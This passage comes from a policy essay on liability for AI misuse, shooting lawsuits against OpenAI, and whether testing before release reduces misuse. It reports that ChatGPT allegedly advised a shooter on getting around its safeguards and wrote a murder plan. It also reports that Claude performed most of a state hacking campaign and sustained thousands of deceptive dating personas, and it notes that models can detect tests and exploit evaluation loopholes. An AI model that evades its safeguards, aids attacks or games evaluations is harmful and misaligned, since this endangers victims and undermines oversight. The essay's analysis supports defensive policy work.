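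OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesperson told NBC that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage anything illegal, according to Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026). The company has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

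The two sides disagree most sharply about what the conversations revealed. Reason argues that the questions had innocent explanations, since someone afraid of school shootings might well ask what happens after one. The complaint says that, taken together, they would have led "any thinking human" to expect an attack. Both could be right, since a question about a shotgun that means almost nothing by itself might mean a lot among months of questions about suicide, guns, crowds and publicity. To judge whether OpenAI should have noticed, a court would need to know how many harmless accounts looked similar. If there were 50,000, a system that caught this one would have raised many false alarms.

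Causation may be an even harder problem for Joshi. According to the complaint, the shotgun failed to fire and the gunman switched to the pistol, so the most direct instructions concerned a gun that did not work. Joshi may do better by arguing that the conversations as a whole helped with the planning or strengthened the decision to attack. OpenAI can reply that a search engine would have supplied the same facts. Uplift trials test across large groups whether a chatbot helps more than a search engine, but a court has to decide this for one person, with no control group.

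Other survivors have sued. Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins each filed a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* that names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Reese Gourley filed suit in August, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026). There is no sign yet of a ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss Joshi's case.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

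OpenAI cannot easily claim that it knew nothing about the person who attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025 the company banned the shooter's account over descriptions of gun violence. Staff debated telling the police and decided not to. The shooter later opened a second account and killed eight people on 10 February 2026.

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, their families and the province of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California. On 7 December OpenAI asked the federal courts to dismiss the cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relies partly on TechCrunch's reporting, the company argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. OpenAI also says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

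Those refusals help OpenAI answer the claim that its product assisted the shooter, though they don't show what the chatbot said in its other replies. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* mentions a magazine report that ChatGPT advised the shooter on getting around its own safeguards. The 1,800 refusals could even hurt the company on the duty to warn, because they suggest that its systems repeatedly detected something wrong.

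The comparison with *Tarasoff* is imperfect because a psychotherapist knows the patient and is trained to judge a threat, while OpenAI has an enormous number of users and may not know who they are. But in this case employees had looked at the account and discussed contacting the police. A duty that applied only when trained staff had found a credible threat would be much narrower than a duty to report every flag.

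If a company's duty covers only what its reviewers find, the company can reduce its legal risk by employing fewer reviewers. A court could prevent this by also asking what a reasonable company would have found. But this test would push companies to read more private conversations and report more innocent people to the police, so it would have to be limited to very serious threats.

The only significant ruling so far is about secrecy. On 3 December a judge refused to seal the shooter's conversations in full, as CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. The judge allowed the parties to black out specific instructions for making weapons and references to third parties. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI is liable, but the released conversations could show outsiders how the safeguards performed over months of real use, which system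 cards rarely do.

A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" for a North Carolina woman to murder her husband and reinforced her delusions about him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If the allegations are true, the case involves both misuse and a product that made its user more dangerous.

### Self-harm and consumer protection

Many of the best-known lawsuits against chatbot companies involve suicide rather than misuse to deliberately harm others. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes one brought by a Canadian mother. In these cases the person who died was the company's own user, and no criminal used the product to harm them, so a victory for the family would not prove that developers owe a duty to strangers.

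These cases can still settle some questions that also arise in misuse cases, such as whether a chatbot is a product. The best-known example is Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies, which she brought after her teenage son's suicide. In an order that Garcia (2025) cites in Senate testimony, the trial judge let most of the claims go ahead despite the company's request to dismiss the case. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Other courts can follow this reasoning but don't have to.

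State attorneys general are using consumer-protection law against AI developers. The Florida Attorney General's Office is suing OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of putting speed ahead of safety and falsely telling users that ChatGPT was safe. In September 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, the state asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

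A consumer claim focuses on what the company told the public, so Florida may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular shooting. If the state wins, developers would have to be more careful about calling a product safe when their own tests suggest otherwise. That would make published test results more reliable, but companies might also publish less. A win would not establish how much testing is enough. Florida also opened a separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in the university shooting.

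### Section 230 and free speech

American websites have a strong defence against lawsuits over what their users post. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". If a man posts a threat on a social network, his victim generally cannot sue the network for publishing it.

In the complaint, Joshi argues that this law does not protect OpenAI, because ChatGPT writes its own answers. The law does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. A developer might reply that the model rearranges other people's writing at a user's request. That argument is persuasive when a chatbot quotes a web page, but much less so when it writes a plan for a particular person. Courts have not settled the question, and the answer may differ between parts of the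 same conversation.

Developers also rely on the First Amendment. The free-speech group FIRE supported an early appeal in the Garcia case so that a higher court could consider whether the amendment protects AI output. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) points out that lawsuits can threaten free speech just as regulation can. If a company had to pay whenever a reader misused a fact, it would remove much useful information. The trial judge in Garcia was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi also rejects this defence.

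The First Amendment does not protect all of a model's answers, even if they are speech. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which a murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals. No mainstream AI developer intends that, so the case is of limited help to victims who sue one. Free speech is a weaker defence against claims that OpenAI should have closed an account or reviewed a flag, because those claims concern the company's conduct as well as the chatbot's words.

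### Should developers be liable for misuse?

In September 2026 several US senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they wanted companies to have a stronger incentive to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, among other harms. That example conflates two problems, an agent acting on its own and a criminal giving it orders. Criminal liability would also need a clear limit. It is easy to justify for executives who hide a dangerous test result, but not for those whose careful tests failed to stop a skilled attacker.

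Apart from the moral case, liability has practical advantages. It covers the many crimes that fall below the states' threshold of 50 victims, and it can compensate the people who were hurt. It doesn't require legislators to predict the next kind of attack. Lawsuits also uncover internal records, as the dispute over the Tumbler Ridge conversations shows.

The main weakness of liability is that courts are slow. More than 19 months after the Florida shooting, no court appears to have decided even whether Joshi's case can go ahead, and OpenAI has since released several new models. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little more reason to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe than a $100 billion one. Rules that apply before release are more useful for preventing disasters of that size.

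Liability can discourage testing. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance of losing a $100 million case, an expected cost of $1 million. Testing and repairing the product would cost $600,000 and halve the chance of harm, but the test records would make a victim twice as likely to win in court. The expected cost of lawsuits would stay at $1 million, so testing would make the public safer but leave the developer $600,000 worse off.

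A safe harbour would correct this by protecting developers that meet a testing standard from lawsuits. In the example, the company would spend $600,000 to avoid $1 million in expected lawsuit costs. Ball's proposal for licensed private auditors works this way, while the certificates that Kierans and colleagues propose would only limit a developer's liability.

The protection does little good if the standard is weak. If a $50,000 checklist earned the same protection as the $600,000 of real work, most companies would choose the checklist. Standards also go out of date, as the saturated tests of hacking and virology show. Full immunity would leave some victims with no one to compensate them except a criminal who has no money. Juries may also treat developers of untested products more harshly than the example assumes. In Carro and Lagnado's study, people judged a developer that skipped its tests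 about as harshly as one that ignored a bad result.

A limited safe harbour seems better than full immunity or no immunity. It could cap damages for a developer that let independent testers attack the product, fixed the flaws they found and kept testing after release. It should apply only to the kinds of misuse the tests covered. A company that had tested thoroughly for misuse involving biological weapons would get no protection in a case like Joshi's, unless it had also tested how its chatbot responds to someone who spends months planning a shooting.

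## Does testing before release reduce misuse afterwards?

Rewarding developers for testing makes sense only if testing prevents harm. It probably prevents some, because test results help a developer decide where to put its strictest safeguards. Those safeguards seem to lead some users to switch to weaker models. But nobody has shown that testing reduces misuse overall. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies' own accounts of misuse they found and stopped.

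### What the companies have found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases of hacking, fraud, propaganda, surveillance and weapons engineering from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, a subscriber used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards.

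In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT in scams involving fake romances, investments and police fines. The network may have contacted hundreds of people, but how much money it took is unknown. OpenAI has also closed accounts linked to Russian and Iranian propaganda. The Russian campaign set up a fake research centre, but local staff, who apparently did not know who employed them, produced much of its material themselves (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). AI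 may therefore account for only part of an operation, even when the misuse is clear.

Google also learns about attacks from the victims, because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first "zero-day" exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. Google may have stopped the attacker before the exploit was widely used. In November, Google reported what it considers the first fully automated AI cyberattack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the attack as fast but easy to trace.

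Companies detect misuse through their own classifiers and investigators, and through tips. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp. One of Anthropic's biology investigations began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. It investigated for ten days, closing accounts and warning the organisations under attack. In November it announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

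People chose the targets and built a program to direct Claude. Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. According to MSSP Alert's *Google*, Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each attempt. A few of the attempts succeeded. Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret.

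If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could in theory attack five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller, because people had to check Claude's output for false claims and because ordinary hacking software already automates many tasks.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tested the model for many of the abilities involved, using hacking puzzles and simulated networks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic had also shown that language models could attack simulated networks of many computers, given software that turned their plans into commands. But Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so no score would automatically have led to stronger safeguards. The tests did not show whether the existing safeguards would withstand a patient state group, or how many real targets such a group could attack at once.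 Monitoring caught the campaign, but not in time to protect every target.

Some security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had published none of the usual technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so other companies could not check the story or look for the same group. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the claims were bold and speculative. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get open models regulated out of existence. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which first gave the rate as "thousands of requests per second" when it was often several per second.

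The complaint about missing evidence was fair, and outsiders still cannot verify the 80% to 90% figure. But later cases support the broader claim that AI agents can carry out most of an attack. Anthropic has since seen the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, and it published technical traces for many of its 2026 cases. Google described agents that broke into a cloud system and then planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

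### Predictions and outcomes

Developers were right to expect more AI-assisted hacking, but many of their tests focus on finding flaws and writing exploits. Anthropic now thinks the greater danger is that attackers can carry out every stage of an attack faster, against more targets and with fewer people. Most of the break-ins by the group that stole the 200 customers' data began with stolen login details. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A model that scores badly on ExploitBench could still be very useful for an attack like that.

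The number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, but the number exploited still roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. These counts don't measure how many people were harmed, since attackers can use one flaw against thousands of organisations.

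Developers seldom test for fraud, so there were few predictions to check. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on over 20 dating apps. In two weeks in April 2026, the personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness. Its instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

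The dating-app case strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. Testing how many deceptive conversations a model can manage might have predicted the scale of the fraud, but training the model to refuse would have done little to stop it. Monitoring accounts was a more promising way to stop it, and Anthropic had eight months' warning because it had reported a smaller romance-scam bot in August 2025.

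OpenAI found that people used its models to detect scams three times as often as to create them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). This is a benefit, but the ratio doesn't show that the models prevent more fraud than they enable. Someone who checks a suspicious message may protect only themselves, while the app studio reached 25,000 people.

Sexual images were the easiest misuse to predict, and a day of testing would very likely have revealed that Grok's image button produced them. A company's tests of its own hosted product do not prevent people from making such images with downloaded models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, confirmed 1,286 AI-made abuse videos in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period of 2024.

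There is no public record of a biological attack carried out with a chatbot's help. This fits the weak results of the large laboratory trial with novices, but it is little evidence of whether safeguards work. In the invented example used earlier to estimate risk, attackers would succeed an average of 0.41 times a year with an unguarded product and 0.11 times with safeguards. A year without an attack would therefore be likely in both cases, with a chance of about 66% without safeguards and 90% with them.

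Anthropic's five biology cases are more informative, although they may not be misuse, because they involved working scientists and the company does not claim that these scientists intended harm. One researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude. Because the classifiers on stronger models block such work, the researcher used two of the weakest models, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. This case is the clearest sign that testing made a difference, since test results had led Anthropic to put stricter classifiers on its stronger models.

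In another case, the operators of a service for virologists responded to Claude's refusals by sending sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic's safeguards limited Claude's contribution but may have barely reduced the total help the scientists received. In two other cases, scientists redesigned toxins largely unimpeded because Anthropic had built its classifiers to stop novices from obtaining known weapons. But the people who most worried Anthropic turned out to be trained researchers in state-supported programmes.

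Only one of Anthropic's cases involved Fable or Mythos, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This could be because their stronger safeguards work, or because people had less access to them. Fable 5 was available to the public for only about nine weeks of the nine-month period, and only vetted organisations had Mythos.

### Why the records cannot settle the question

Companies choose which misuse cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, so its published cases don't show what typical misuse looks like. They include some embarrassing failures, such as a surveillance case in which Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. Other companies may leave such cases out.

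Trends in misuse are hard to measure because nobody can count the misuse that companies fail to detect. Suppose 10,000 people misuse a product in one year and the company catches 8% of them, so it bans 800. The next year 8,000 people misuse it, but better monitoring catches 20%, so the company bans 1,600. Bans have doubled even though misuse has fallen by a fifth. The figure of 832 banned accounts is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people used Claude and what share of the hackers Anthropic caught.

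Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers rarely limit themselves to one platform and sometimes use several AI models, so two companies may both count the same gang.

The main problem is that nobody knows how much misuse would have occurred without the tests. Comparing careful companies with careless ones would not reliably show this, because attackers can move between them. If a gang leaves a well-guarded product for a weaker one, misuse falls at the first company and rises at the second, but the gang's victims are no better off.

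Companies could at least estimate how much misuse they miss. Suppose a company's own monitoring finds 200 abusive accounts, and outsiders independently report 50, of which the company had already found 10. The company caught 20% of the outside sample. If it caught the same share of all abusive accounts, there are about 1,000 in total, and about 760 are still unknown. This estimate would be more useful than a count of bans, though it would be too low if both methods tended to find the same careless criminals.

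### Testing that continues after release

Monitoring after release lets a developer see how its product holds up against real attackers with their own money and plans, which it could not test beforehand. Monitoring is increasingly valuable because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Findings from monitoring can improve the next round of tests. Anthropic updated its classifiers after studying the 832 banned accounts. It also found people using Claude to develop software for rockets and drones, and has since introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Its researchers created new tests of how well models can locate people from scraps of information and engineer drones to hit moving targets. When companies share incidents, other companies can learn from them too,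 as OpenAI did from WhatsApp's tip. The American state laws on incident reports probably wouldn't cover most of these cases, because those laws concern much larger disasters.

Even a quick response may come too late. Anthropic banned the consultant who built the Malian surveillance system, but the system kept working because it runs on local models. The operators of the virologists' service regained access within days of their ban. A fast fix helps most when an attacker still needs the model, as in a fraud that depends on thousands of new messages every day.

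Monitoring also intrudes considerably on people's privacy. Anthropic examined unpublished grant applications and progress reports to investigate the biology cases, though it does not accuse the scientists who wrote them of meaning harm. It withheld their names and institutions when it published the cases, but its staff had seen the work. Monitoring can also affect people who never chose to use Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, and that these included personal information.

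Anthropic argues that it needs stored records to recognise biological misuse, because individual requests often look harmless. This argument is convincing for advanced virology, where one missed case could be a disaster, but it is a poor reason to let staff read everyone's conversations in search of petty fraud. A developer can reduce the intrusion by letting staff read only conversations with serious warning signs and deleting the rest soon afterwards. An outside auditor could check that the developer keeps to these limits.

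### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Critics of restrictions on AI models would rather strengthen society's defences, and some recent attacks support their case. According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), the automated attack system that Google described exploited flaws for which fixes already existed. Installing those fixes would have protected organisations from the exploits, whichever model the attackers used. Given the 1.4% figure, a hospital that cannot repair everything could start with the flaws that attackers are known to use.

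But patching does not stop someone who logs in with a stolen password, as happened in many of the break-ins Anthropic described. Patching also takes time, so a hospital that updates its software once a month cannot rely on it against attackers who need three hours. Safeguards on the model can slow some of these attackers while the hospital installs the patches.

Screening DNA orders also works no matter which model a novice uses. But it would not stop a laboratory that already has the virus, and Anthropic believes the bird flu researcher's group probably had it. Classifiers, account checks and government inspections of laboratories are more useful in such cases.

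Screening also has to keep up with AI. Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that some DNA screening software missed toxins that AI had redesigned. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers could improve the software because they had tested it against AI's designs. Developers' tests can also reveal weaknesses in such defences, which is a reason to share the results with DNA suppliers and security teams.

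Cutting tests to fund better uses elsewhere also works only if someone can move the money. A county hospital does not receive the savings when Anthropic cancels a red-team exercise, though governments could tax developers to pay for patching and DNA screening. For phishing and most fraud, an extra dollar probably does more good at banks, phone companies and email providers than in another test of whether a model refuses to help. For biological weapons, neither safeguards on models nor DNA screening covers every route, so cutting one to pay for the other would be a poor trade.
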